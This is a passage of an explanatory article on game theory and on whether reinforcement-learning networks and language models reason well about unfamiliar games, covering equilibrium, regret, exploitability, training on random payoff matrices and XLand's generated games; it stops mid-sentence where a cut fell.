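# Do learned agents play unfamiliar strategic games well? Evidence from reinforcement-learning agents and language models

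## What would show that an agent can reason about a game it has never seen?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations, called games, in which the best choice for one party, or player, depends on what the others choose. Chess, poker, auctions and price wars are all games in this sense. Researchers have built many programs that learn to play games, some from millions of rounds of practice and others, the large language models behind chatbots, mostly from text. The best programs beat any human at Go and at some forms of poker. How well they play unfamiliar games is a separate question, and it is harder to test than it may look because a program can score well in a new game without reasoning about it. It may have used a rule of thumb that happens to fit the game, or faced a weak opponent.

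### A small game, solved

The simplest games can be written as a payoff matrix, a table that shows each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In the matrix below, two players called Row and Column choose their actions at the same time. Each number is Row's payoff, and Column loses the same amount.

| | Column's first action | Column's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row's first action | 3 | −1 |
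| Row's second action | −2 | 1 |

This is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is the other's loss. A general-sum game has no such restriction, so each cell needs two numbers, and the players' interests may partly align.

If Row knew that Column would pick the first column, Row should pick the first row and get 3. That is Row's best response, meaning the action, or mix of actions, that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. No single cell of this table is a Nash equilibrium. From the top left, where Row gets 3, Column would switch to the second column to get 1. Row would then switch to the second row, Column back to the first column, and Row back to the first row, which returns them to the top left.

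The players can instead use mixed strategies, choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can mix. To find the equilibrium here, let *p* be the probability that Row plays the first row. Row's average payoff is then 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2 if Column plays the first column, and −*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p* if Column plays the second. Column wants Row's payoff to be low, so if one column gives Row less, Column should always play it. Column has reason to mix only when the two payoffs are equal, which happens at *p* = 3/7. Similarly, if Column plays the first column with probability *q*, Row has reason to mix only when 4*q* − 1 = 1 − 3*q*, which gives *q* = 2/7. With these probabilities, Row wins 1/7 per round on average, which is the value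 of the game.

The key step here is applying the indifference principle. The textbook chapter *Mixed Strategies and the Indifference Principle* states that each player's equilibrium mix must leave the other indifferent among all the actions the other uses. Suppose the 3 in the table becomes a 6. Row's first action now looks more attractive, yet in the new equilibrium Row plays it less often, with probability 3/10 instead of 3/7. The larger payoff gives Column more reason to avoid the first column, so Row must play the first action less often to keep Column indifferent. A program that simply favoured large payoffs would play it more often, which is the wrong adjustment.

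The principle also means that an agent's score can mislead. Against Column's equilibrium mix, Row averages 1/7 from either row, and so from any mix of the two. A Row that always plays the first row therefore does as well against that opponent as a perfect player would, but it loses 1 every round to an opponent that notices the habit.

### Regret and exploitability

Two measures distinguish these cases. Regret is how much more a player could have earned with a best response to what the others did. Exploitability is how much best-responding opponents can gain against a strategy or a pair of strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a pair of strategies is the sum of the two players' regrets, and it is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium.

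| How they play | Row's average payoff | Row's regret | Column's regret | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play the equilibrium | 1/7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both mix evenly | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Row always plays the first row, Column the equilibrium | 1/7 | 0 | 8/7 | 8/7 |
| Both always choose their first action | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When both players mix evenly, Row averages 1/4. Row could have averaged 1 by always playing the first row, and Column could have held Row's average to 0 by always playing the second column. When both always play their first action, Row has no regret. Column loses 3 but could have gained 1, so its regret is 4.

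The trap shown in the third line of the table also occurs in practice. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) tested language models against equilibrium opponents in 27 card games that they had solved exactly. The five strongest models broke even, although models typically did not randomise as the equilibrium does. An opponent that learns from the player's earlier choices is a harder test. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), when models had no randomising tool, such an opponent earned 16 to 56 percent more than its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model.

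Exploitability figures from different studies are not directly comparable, because authors scale them differently. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library of games for machine-learning research, calls the sum of the players' regrets NashConv and reserves "exploitability" for the average. Condorelli and Furlan (2025), in *Deep Learning Across Games*, report the larger of the two regrets as a share of the gap between a player's highest and lowest payoffs. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, divide the sum of the regrets by twice that gap. The evenly mixing pair above therefore scores 1, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.10 on these four measures, respectively. Nie and colleagues count a game as solved when the score is below 0.10, so this pair is exactly at their threshold.

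### How programs come to play games

A reinforcement-learning agent is usually a neural network that takes the state of the game as input and outputs a probability for each action. After each batch of play, a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent may train against copies or earlier versions of itself (self-play) or against a varied population of other agents. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a poker agent against a league of its strongest past versions, a store of other past versions, and a set of hand-written weak players, some too aggressive and some too cautious. Unless its designers chose a more general format, an agent like this has inputs and outputs built for one game, so it cannot play a different one at all.

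Language models have the opposite problem. They are first trained to predict text, and that text contains many discussions of well-known games, often with the solution attached, so a correct answer in a famous game may be recalled from training. After training, anyone can describe a game to them in words. In *GENSTRAT*, the model receives a rulebook, and at each turn it also gets everything a player in its seat could have observed and a list of legal actions. It replies with one of those actions in a fixed format. In a reasoning mode, it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The model's weights do not change while it plays.

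### What is new about a new game

What counts as unfamiliar depends on that history, and experimenters have varied several different things.

The mildest change is a new opponent in a familiar game. Murgoci and colleagues tested their agent in the same small poker games it had trained on, against hand-written players excluded from training. Success on this test shows that the agent can adjust to an unfamiliar opponent, but not that it can understand new rules.

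A second option is to keep the payoffs and change the names or the story. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, can be rewritten to be about two firms or reduced to a table of payoffs. If the payoffs fully describe what the players want, correct play stays the same, so any change in behaviour suggests that the agent is responding to the names or story rather than the payoffs. Nie and colleagues describe a language model that did well on famous named games and failed on most unnamed payoff matrices.

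New payoffs are more demanding, because the right play itself can change, as it did when the 3 became a 6. A well-known game whose payoffs, action names or story an experimenter has changed is an *altered* game. Experimenters can also have a program draw games from a large family, which makes them *procedurally generated*. Condorelli and Furlan trained networks on a billion random payoff matrices and calculated that the chance of any two expressing the same preferences was virtually zero. That disposes of memorised solutions. It leaves rules of thumb in play, and some of these are surprisingly good in small games. One such rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Nie and colleagues found that it solved 72 percent of their random 2×2 games by their standard, and only 10 percent of the 7×7 ones. (In the worked game it sends Row to the first row and Column to the second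 column, for an exploitability of 2.)

It helps to test agents on larger games than they trained on. A general method for finding equilibria should still work on these games, at least until the arithmetic becomes too long, whereas habits that suit small games should fail. Nie and colleagues, for example, trained models on 2×2 and 3×3 matrices and then tested them on sizes up to 7×7.

The most ambitious tests change the rules. They aim to measure what Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, call by its established name, general game playing, which is the ability to play arbitrary unseen games from their rules alone. *GENSTRAT* tests this by generating two-player betting games with different decks, betting orders, auctions and side conditions. One game has an eight-card deck, three private cards per player and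 an option to peek at an opposing card at a 50 percent risk of paying a chip. Shadarevian and colleagues note that new games prevent a model from recalling a solution but still let it use general strategic knowledge from elsewhere, which they want to measure. A model that has learned from a lot of writing about poker still starts with an advantage in these betting games.

Any test in this range can use held-out games, which experimenters keep out of training and use only for testing. But a single good result on one held-out game is weak evidence, whichever kind of novelty the game involves. The evidence is much stronger if the agent's play changes when the equilibrium changes and otherwise stays the same. Swapping the two rows of the worked game should swap Row's probabilities. Adding 10 to all of Row's payoffs should change nothing. Doubling the 3 should make Row play that row less. A memorised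 answer probably couldn't pass all of these tests, and most simple rules of thumb would fail at least one. An agent could still pass by using a learned shortcut that approximates equilibrium over the range tested, in which case it would be useful to know how far that range extends.

### Four ways of doing well

So far equilibrium has served as the measure of good play. Many experiments instead report how often the agent won, how much it earned, or how well all the players did together. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

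Whether an agent wins depends on which opponents it faces. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, lost more than 97 percent of its games to an adversary that Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained specifically against it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The adversary won by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing good Go, and human experts could learn the trick and use it themselves. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) reports that the programs that came second and third in that year's computer poker competition would have lost more to a worst-case opponent than they would have by folding every hand. Li and colleagues guard against a related problem when they develop search programs. A candidate scored against one fixed opponent may adapt to that opponent's flaws, so once progress against the opponent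 levels off, they replace it with the reigning champion.

Earning reward also differs from winning often, since a player can win many small amounts and lose a few large ones. When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked twelve language models by wins instead of by chips, the order changed somewhat, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. An equilibrium strategy can also earn less than is possible. In the worked game, an equilibrium Row makes 1/7 whatever Column does, but if Column mixes evenly, a Row that noticed this and always played the first row would make 1. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) show in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* how large this gap can get. They had 43 programs from old tournaments, some of them deliberately weak, play matches of 1,000 rounds. The equilibrium strategy, choosing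 at random with equal probabilities, earned an average of 0 per match. The best program earned 288, and no other program in the pool beat it by more than about 4. So a player can exploit others without losing much to any opponent in the pool. Lanctot and colleagues argue for reporting both average reward and exploitability, which seems right because a player can score well on one and terribly on the other.

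In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play guarantees a minimum average payoff whatever the opponent does. For Row, that minimum is 1/7. If such a game has several equilibria, each player's expected payoff is the same in all of them, and the two players can use strategies from different equilibria without either doing worse. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that none of these guarantees carries over to games that are not zero-sum.

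In Garrido-Merchán's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate earn 3 each, two who both defect earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either choice, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Two agents that cooperate score badly on exploitability, since each could gain 2 by defecting, yet each earns three times what the equilibrium pays. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes a different target for learning in games of mixed motives, which is to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes, where no player could do better without another doing worse. The payoff table isn't enough to determine whether an agent that cooperates here has understood the game better or worse than one that defects. That depends on what its designers wanted from it and on whether the game repeats.

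A further difficulty is that a game can have several equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other the football. They get 2 and 1 if both go to the opera, 1 and 2 if both go to the football, and nothing if they go separately. Each shared outing is an equilibrium. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, so they miss each other five times in nine and average only 2/3 apiece. If one player follows the opera equilibrium and the other the football equilibrium, both get nothing, even though each has played their part in an equilibrium. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one to play, even when the choice looks obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of Hi-lo, in which two players get 10 each for matching on one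 option, 1 each for matching on the other, and nothing for a mismatch. Matching on the poor option is an equilibrium too. Players need some further principle to choose between equilibria. Candidates include the highest joint payoff and risk dominance, which roughly favours the option that is safer when the other player's choice is in doubt.

The other player may also not be playing an equilibrium strategy. People and programs may reason only a step or two ahead or make mistakes, and in a general-sum game an equilibrium strategy offers no guarantee against them like Row's 1/7. For example, always going to the opera is one player's part of an equilibrium, but it earns nothing if the partner always goes to the football. An agent in that position does better by predicting its partner than by finding an equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes five goals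 that Yoav Shoham and colleagues set out in 2007 for agents that learn alongside one another: settling on a stable strategy in self-play, responding optimally to opponents who do not change, reaching equilibrium, guaranteeing at least the equilibrium payoff, and serving the joint welfare of the players. No existing algorithm meets all five in general games. Nie and colleagues limited their tests to two-player zero-sum matrices, where a standard calculation finds an equilibrium and exploitability gives an exact check on any answer.

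## Can a network trained on random payoff matrices solve new ones?

Random payoff matrices are about the simplest way to test whether a learned player can handle new games. A program can generate any number of them with almost no repeats, and it is easy to calculate how far an answer is from equilibrium. The first results were discouraging. Later ones are much better, but the size of the improvement depends on which games the network was trained on.

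### An early network and its rules of thumb

Zizzo and Sgroi (2001), in *Bounded-Rational Behavior by Neural Networks in Normal Form Games*, trained small neural networks on 2,000 random 3×3 games. Each payoff was a random number between 0 and 1, and each game had exactly one pure equilibrium, in which neither player randomizes. The network took in all 18 payoffs, nine for each player, and produced two numbers that stood for a row: (1, 0) for the top, (0, 1) for the middle and (0, 0) for the bottom. The training algorithm compared this output with the equilibrium row and adjusted the network to reduce the error, so the network learned from correct answers rather than by playing the games.

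On 2,000 new games of the same kind, networks trained to the loosest of three standards gave both outputs within 0.05 of the correct values for the equilibrium row in 60 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Training to the strictest standard raised the figure to 67 percent. Some of the remaining outputs favored the right row but fell outside the 0.05 margin. Rounding each output to 0 or 1 gave the right row about 80 percent of the time, and further training did not improve that result.

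Zizzo and Sgroi then compared the networks' choices with those of several simple rules. The Naive rule is to pick the row where one's own payoffs have the highest total, which is the best choice against an opponent who picks at random. The L2 (level 2) rule is to play the best response to an opponent who follows the Naive rule. Suppose Top gives the row player 6 if the column player goes left and 0 if the column player goes right, Bottom gives 3 and 2, and the column player always gets more by going right. A Naive row player picks Top, because its payoffs total 6 and Bottom's total 5. An L2 row player expects the column player to go right and so picks Bottom, which is the equilibrium choice.

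These rules find the equilibrium surprisingly often. L2 does so in 88 percent of the test games, Naive in 67 percent, and even copying the answer from the most similar training game in 63 percent. A success rate between 60 and 80 percent is therefore weak evidence of equilibrium reasoning. L2 also described the networks' behavior best, matching 76 percent of their choices exactly, compared with 67 percent for equilibrium, 56 percent for Naive and 51 percent for copying. Sgroi and Zizzo (2008), in *Learning to play 3x3 games*, describe the learned rules as close to "payoff dominance" and the best response to it. By payoff dominance they mean the Naive rule, though game theorists more often use the term for an equilibrium that is better for everyone. The description can't be complete, because a network that followed L2 perfectly would have found more equilibria than these networks did.

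In 2,000 games with no pure equilibrium, the networks still committed to a single row about 83 percent of the time, which an observant opponent could exploit.

Zizzo and Sgroi blamed the learning algorithm. It adjusts the network in small steps that each reduce the error, so it can get stuck at a solution that no small step improves, and they argued that finding the best solution would take impractically long. But their results seem more consistent with too few training examples, since the networks reached very low error on the training games and still picked the wrong row in a fifth of the new ones.

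### Learning from a billion games

Condorelli and Furlan used about half a million times as many games and no answer key. They trained two networks, one to play Row and one to play Column, by repeating these steps:

1. A program draws 128 new random games, with each player's payoffs drawn independently and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Both networks receive both players' payoffs, and each outputs a mixed strategy for every game.
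3. The training algorithm calculates each network's regret, given the mix that the other network has just produced.
4. It adjusts each network's weights slightly to reduce the square of that regret, treating the other network's strategy as fixed.

The games are then permanently discarded. After 8.4 million repetitions, the networks have trained on just over a billion games, in separate runs for 2×2 and 3×3 games.

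The squaring matters. Write *R* for a network's regret and *π* for its payoff. The best payoff available against a fixed opponent doesn't depend on the network's own weights, so the gradient of *R* is minus the gradient of *π*, and

∇(*R*²) = 2*R*∇*R* = −2*R*∇*π*.

Reducing squared regret thus pushes the weights in the same direction as raising the payoff, but the push weakens as regret approaches zero. When Condorelli and Furlan tried maximising payoff instead, play did not settle down. The players in the previous section's worked game cycle through the payoff table in much the same way. The training objective does not explicitly include equilibrium, but both regrets are zero exactly when the two strategies form an equilibrium.

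The test sets contained 131,072 new games of each size. As before, the score is the larger regret as a share of the payoff range, but here it is averaged over games.

| | All games | No pure equilibrium | One pure equilibrium | Several pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2, trained networks | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2×2, random play | 0.259 | 0.154 | 0.295 | 0.154 |
| 3×3, trained networks | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
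| 3×3, random play | 0.213 | 0.188 | 0.230 | 0.189 |

Leonidas Spiliopoulos trained networks against one another on random games in 2011 and 2012, and found equilibrium play in 62 percent of 3×3 games with a single pure equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan, whose networks reach 96 percent by the same measure, attribute the difference mainly to computing power. L2 would probably also fall short of 96 percent, judging by its 88 percent in Zizzo and Sgroi's games.

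The averages hide some games that the networks play badly. In one 3×3 game in a hundred, the score was about 0.14 or worse. The networks are also weakest in games where the only equilibrium is mixed. In those games, their regret is about 5 percent of that of random play in 2×2 games and 18 percent in 3×3 games. The figures are roughly 22 and 31 percent for 4×4 and 5×5 games, where Condorelli and Furlan trained larger networks on four times as many games. This weakness is not surprising, because mixed equilibria are harder to find. A player can find a pure equilibrium by comparing each cell with others in its row and column, but finding a mixed one requires working out which actions belong in the mix and then solving equations for their exact probabilities.

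### A method or a set of habits?

Low regret alone doesn't show how the networks arrive at their answers. Some of the changes to a game described in the previous section help distinguish equilibrium play from simpler rules.

In a general-sum game with only a mixed equilibrium, the indifference principle implies that the row player's mix of strategies depends on the column player's payoffs, not on the row player's own. Condorelli and Furlan found this pattern in their networks for 2×2 games. When they changed one player's payoffs, the opponent's mix shifted and that player's own mix stayed the same.

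Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change a game's equilibria. The payoffs in the training games all had the same mean and variance, so Condorelli and Furlan tested the networks outside that range by rescaling and shifting each player's payoffs by random amounts. The average score, where lower is better, rose from 0.001 to 0.005, and in games with only a mixed equilibrium it rose from 0.007 to 0.022. The networks still play well, but rescaling would not have affected a true equilibrium calculation.

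In the most informative test, networks were trained on a quarter of all 2×2 games and tested on the other three quarters. The result depended heavily on which quarter they trained on.

| What the training quarter contained | Average score on the rest | Score where the only equilibrium is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Every kind of strategic situation | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Half of the games with a mixed-only equilibrium or several equilibria removed | 0.036 | 0.061 |
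| Most of the games with a mixed-only equilibrium or several equilibria removed | 0.206 | 0.513 |

When the training games covered every kind of situation, the networks did nearly as well as if they had trained on everything. When most of the harder kinds were missing, they did little better overall than random play. In games with only a mixed equilibrium, they did more than three times worse than random play does across such games, presumably because they committed to single actions, as they had learned to do in other games. The networks can therefore approximate equilibrium in games far from those they trained on if the games are of a familiar kind, but they do not seem to derive the right play for kinds that were rare in training.

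Condorelli and Furlan report that networks shown only their own payoffs learn to follow the Naive rule, choosing the action that earns the most on average against a random opponent. This is sensible here because each player's payoffs are independent of the other's, so a network's own payoffs give no clue about what the opponent will do. The same training procedure can therefore produce either near-equilibrium play or a crude rule of thumb, depending on whether the networks see their opponent's payoffs.

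### Which equilibrium do the networks choose?

When a game has several equilibria, low regret doesn't show which one the networks play. In the stag hunt, the standard example, two hunters choose separately between a stag, which takes both to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
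| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning both players prefer it, but hunting stag is risky. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects a payoff of 2 from stag and 3 from hare. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter will join in with probability above 3/4.

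John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made this idea precise in 1988 with risk dominance. For each pure equilibrium of a 2×2 game, they calculated what each player would lose by deviating alone and multiplied the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter who abandons the stag equilibrium loses 4 − 3 = 1, so its product is 1. A hunter loses 3 − 0 = 3 by abandoning the hare equilibrium, so its product is 9, which makes hunting hare risk-dominant.

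Condorelli and Furlan found that their networks played the risk-dominant equilibrium in 99 percent of 2×2 games with several equilibria. They did so in 76 percent of such 3×3 games, where Harsanyi and Selten's definition of risk dominance is more complicated. When one equilibrium of a 2×2 game was better for both players and another was risk-dominant, as in the stag hunt, the networks still chose the risk-dominant one 98 percent of the time. In the corresponding 3×3 games, they chose it 65 percent of the time and the better one 29 percent. In a stag hunt where the better equilibrium gives each player 4 and the risk-dominant one gives each 3, these networks would be almost unexploitable but would each earn 3.

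The training process may explain this. Untrained networks play more or less at random, and the best response to a random partner in the stag hunt is to hunt hare. Once both networks lean towards hare, neither gains by switching to stag. Economists have reached similar conclusions from models of evolving populations, as a later section describes. But the outcome isn't inevitable. In a 2003 study by Selten and colleagues, which Condorelli and Furlan discuss, groups of students wrote and revised game-playing programs over a semester, and the programs favoured the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Condorelli and Furlan suspect that two people playing together might therefore outscore two of their networks.

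The networks did reliably develop a shared convention. Condorelli and Furlan saw almost no difference in behaviour between training runs that began from different random weights. Zizzo and Sgroi likewise found that networks trained on different sets of single-equilibrium games tended to choose the same equilibrium in games with several. Networks with similar training might therefore coordinate well with one another, but this would not show how well they would do with an unfamiliar partner.

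### Building in the irrelevance of order

Listing the rows of a payoff matrix in a different order doesn't change the game. Condorelli and Furlan's networks had to learn this from examples, and did so fairly well. In games with several pure equilibria, reordering the actions shifted their strategies by less than 0.01 on average in 2×2 games and by roughly 0.05 in 3×3 games, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of possible orderings grows from 36 in a 3×3 game to more than 1.6 billion in an 8×8 game, so learning from examples that they are all equivalent soon becomes wasteful.

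*Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (Marris, Gemp and colleagues, 2022) builds this fact into a network called a Neural Equilibrium Solver. Each of its main layers has the same shape as the payoff table. A layer updates each cell by combining the cell's current value with summaries, such as sums or averages, of its row, its column and the whole table. It applies the same weights to every cell. Reordering the rows moves the cells but leaves these summaries unchanged, so the output is reordered in the same way. The number of weights also doesn't depend on the number of actions, so one network can accept games of different sizes.

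The solver mainly looks for a looser kind of solution than a Nash equilibrium. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator picks a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take, and no player can gain by disobeying. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, each player must decide whether to obey before hearing the recommendation. Both kinds are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and in two-player zero-sum games, each player's overall mix of actions in a coarse correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

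Marris and colleagues trained a solver on 8×8 games and tested it on other sizes without further training. They measured how much the players could gain in total by ignoring the mediator, with payoffs scaled to a variance of 1. This possible gain was 0.016 on new 8×8 games and zero, to four decimal places, on 16×16, 32×32 and 64×64 games. These results are impressive, but the network had trained to select one particular equilibrium, and on 16×16 games its answers were about 20 times further from that target than on 8×8 games. It also failed badly on smaller games. On 4×4 games the possible gain was 4.4, against 1.1 if the mediator picked every combination with equal probability. A solver trained on 4×4 games scored 0.027, so small games are not hard in themselves. A general method for finding equilibria would not fail when the problem got easier, so the 8×8 network's calculation must be partly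 tuned to the size of the games it trained on.

Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *NfgTransformer*, achieved the same property in a different way. Their network represents each action by a list of numbers. All the lists start at zero, so the network initially doesn't distinguish between actions. In each round of processing, it updates every action's list using the payoffs of all the combinations in which that action appears. Attention, the core mechanism of language models, determines the weight of each combination and doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. After the last round, the network turns each list into the probability of playing that action. Liu and colleagues trained it to reduce the largest gain any player could make by deviating.

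They compared it with other designs on random games of four sizes. The scores below are that largest gain, again with payoffs scaled to a variance of 1, so they aren't directly comparable with Condorelli and Furlan's.

| | 2 players, 16 actions each | 2 players, 64 actions each | 3 players, 8 actions each | 3 players, 16 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.391 | 0.325 | 0.174 | 0.138 |
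| Neural Equilibrium Solver | 0.083 | 0.164 | 0.148 | 0.114 |
| NfgTransformer, 8 rounds | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.030 |

The number of rounds mattered most. In two-player games with 16 actions, the score fell from 0.209 with two rounds to 0.043 with four and 0.031 with eight. Making the lists longer helped much less. This pattern looks more like a calculation that approaches the answer in stages than a lookup.

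After training a network on 22 types of game from the economics literature, Liu and colleagues also inspected how it processed a held-out game of price competition between two firms. At first, each action gave equal weight to everything the other firm might do. One round later, most of the weight had moved to the other firm's best response, and by the last few rounds the weight from every action was on the other firm's equilibrium price. This illustration comes from a single game with a pure equilibrium, of a type included in the training set. But nobody had programmed the sequence, and it is some of the most direct evidence that a trained network does something like equilibrium reasoning internally.

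If reordering the players or actions only reorders a network's output, the network cannot find some equilibria. Liu and colleagues prove that such a network must treat two actions with identical payoffs identically, and must treat two players in symmetric positions alike. In the battle of the sexes, each player is the mirror image of the other, with opera and football exchanged. A solver that respects this symmetry cannot choose the equilibrium where both players go to the opera, or the one where both go to football, because each favours one player. The only Nash equilibrium it can choose is the mixed one, which gives each player an expected payoff of 2/3. A solver for correlated equilibria can recommend that both go to the opera half the time and to football the other half, which gives each an average payoff of 3/2. But the players then need a mediator, or at least a coin that both can see.

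### What learnability theory guarantees

All these results are experimental. Condorelli and Furlan know of no proof that their training process must lead to equilibrium play. But there is a theory of when good scores on training games carry over to new ones.

A small change in payoffs can move a game's equilibrium abruptly, but it only slightly changes how much a player could gain by switching strategies, so a network can be nearly right both before and after the change. *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Row earns 0.5 from one action and slightly less than 0.5 from another. Raising the lower payoff to slightly more than 0.5 moves the game's only equilibrium to the other action. A network that had to reproduce exact equilibria would have to learn many such jumps. But a player who keeps the old action after the change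 loses only the tiny difference between the two payoffs. The paper proves more generally that if no payoff changes by more than *δ*, the largest gain from deviating from a given set of strategies changes by at most 2*δ*.

They derive two results from this. First, with enough training games, a network's average score on those games is, with high probability, close to its expected score on new ones. Second, under a mild condition on the set of functions the network can represent, the function with the best training score has, with high probability, nearly the best expected score of any function in the set. This is what "learnable" means in probably approximately correct learning theory.

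The theorems make no assumption about what the games are like, but they require the training and test games to be independent draws from the same distribution, with a fixed number of players and actions. That covers Condorelli and Furlan's main test, but not the training quarters or a jump from 8×8 to 64×64 games. The guarantee also concerns average performance, so a function can satisfy it and still play very badly in rare games. If no function in the set plays well, the best of them won't either. The guarantee also assumes that the function with the best training score can be found. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually intractable for neural networks, so in practice they use the same kind of gradual adjustment as other researchers. Zizzo and Sgroi's worry about getting stuck therefore remains open in theory, though it has mattered less in practice than they expected.

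### What the networks receive that most agents do not

The networks in these experiments are given the entire payoff table, including the other player's exact payoffs. Language models fine-tuned on payoff matrices get the same table as text. Most players have to infer at least some of this information. The Naive rule returned when Condorelli and Furlan hid the opponent's payoffs, which suggests that the networks' play depends heavily on seeing them.

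During training, Condorelli and Furlan's networks also received feedback based on the opponent's exact mixed strategy, whereas a real player usually sees only the action the opponent played. The researchers repeated the 2×2 experiment with sampled actions. The networks still learned pure equilibria, but in games with only a mixed equilibrium the average score worsened from 0.007 to 0.06. With plain regret instead of squared regret, it was 0.18, slightly worse than random play. The researchers attribute the problem more to the training objective than to the noise, so a better objective might fix it.

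At least for 2×2 games, the training games also include a very close match for nearly every test game. Once the payoffs are scaled, a 2×2 game has only four free numbers, so a billion samples are equivalent to a grid with about 180 points along each dimension. A 3×3 game has 14 free numbers, so the same billion samples are equivalent to fewer than five points along each dimension, which probably helps explain why the 3×3 results are worse. No feasible sample could densely cover the 16×16 games in Liu and colleagues' tests, so the network has to rely much more on its built-in structure and repeated rounds of calculation. Its random test games still come from the same distribution as its training games.

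Many games are too large to write out as a payoff table. A player who may face 20 situations, with two options in each, has 2²⁰ complete plans, so the table would need more than a million rows. Agents for such games usually learn by playing them.

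## Do reinforcement-learning agents trained on many generated games play new ones strategically?

Reinforcement-learning agents usually learn one game at a time. AlphaZero beat champion programs in chess, shogi and Go with a single learning method, but it trained separately on each game, as DeepMind noted when announcing an attempt to train one agent on a huge range of games (*Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, 2021). In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on about 700,000 generated games in XLand, a simulated 3D environment, then tested them on games held out of training. The agents earned reward in nearly all of the new games, but it is less clear whether they played them strategically.

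### Games written as logical formulas

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of other players, or co-players. The world is a walled landscape of floors and ramps, with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player sees the world in the first person, can pick up objects and has one of two gadgets. One gadget freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other "tags" an object or player, removing it from the world for three seconds. An episode lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes.

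The game consists of one goal per player, written as a logical formula that uses "and", "or" and "not" to join statements such as *near(purple sphere, black cube)* or *hold(me, yellow sphere)*. A player earns 1 at every time step when its formula is true and 0 otherwise. There are about 200 basic statements. If each goal has three alternatives of three statements each, there are more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

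Hide-and-seek needs only one statement per player:

- Seeker's goal: *see(me, opponent)*
- Hider's goal: *not(see(opponent, me))*

"Me" is the seeker in the first formula and the hider in the second, so the first is true whenever the seeker can see the hider, and the second is true the rest of the time. If the seeker sees the hider for 300 of the 900 steps, the seeker earns 300 and the hider 600. Their rewards always add up to 900, so this is strategically the same as a zero-sum game. At the other extreme, if two players both want the yellow pyramid near the yellow sphere, they always earn reward together. Stooke and colleagues generated test games across the whole range between these extremes.

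A player is given its own goal but not the other players' goals. It isn't told its reward either, so it has to judge from what it sees whether its goal is met.

### Training that adapts to the agent

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn much from. The training process therefore filters them:

1. A program proposes a world, a game and co-players, and rejects any world or game reserved for testing.
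2. The agent plays ten episodes of the task, and so does a control player that acts at random.
3. The program accepts the task only if the agent rarely scores very high on it, the agent reliably beats the random player, and the random player does badly.
4. The agent trains on the accepted tasks by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The best thresholds for step 3 change as the agent improves. Stooke and colleagues therefore trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another, they replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and randomly adjusted some of the copy's settings.

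The whole process ran for five generations. The best agent of each generation joined the pool of co-players for later ones and also served as a teacher. For the first 4 billion steps, new agents trained partly to match the teacher's action probabilities, a technique called distillation. The first two generations also had a reward that encouraged exploration. After an agent achieved its goal, it earned reward for undoing it, then for achieving it again, and so on.

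The task filter mattered most. Removing it cut performance on the agent's weaker games by about 65 percent, compared with about 20 percent for removing the population. The filter also gradually moved training towards more competitive games and stronger co-players, though nobody had programmed it to select for either.

### Where Nash equilibrium enters the score

A reward of 300 may be excellent in one game and poor in another, so the researchers needed an estimate of the best achievable reward for each goal. For a given goal, let *R*(*π*, *c*) be the average reward, across many worlds, that agent *π* earns when *c* describes the co-players and their goals. The normalised score is

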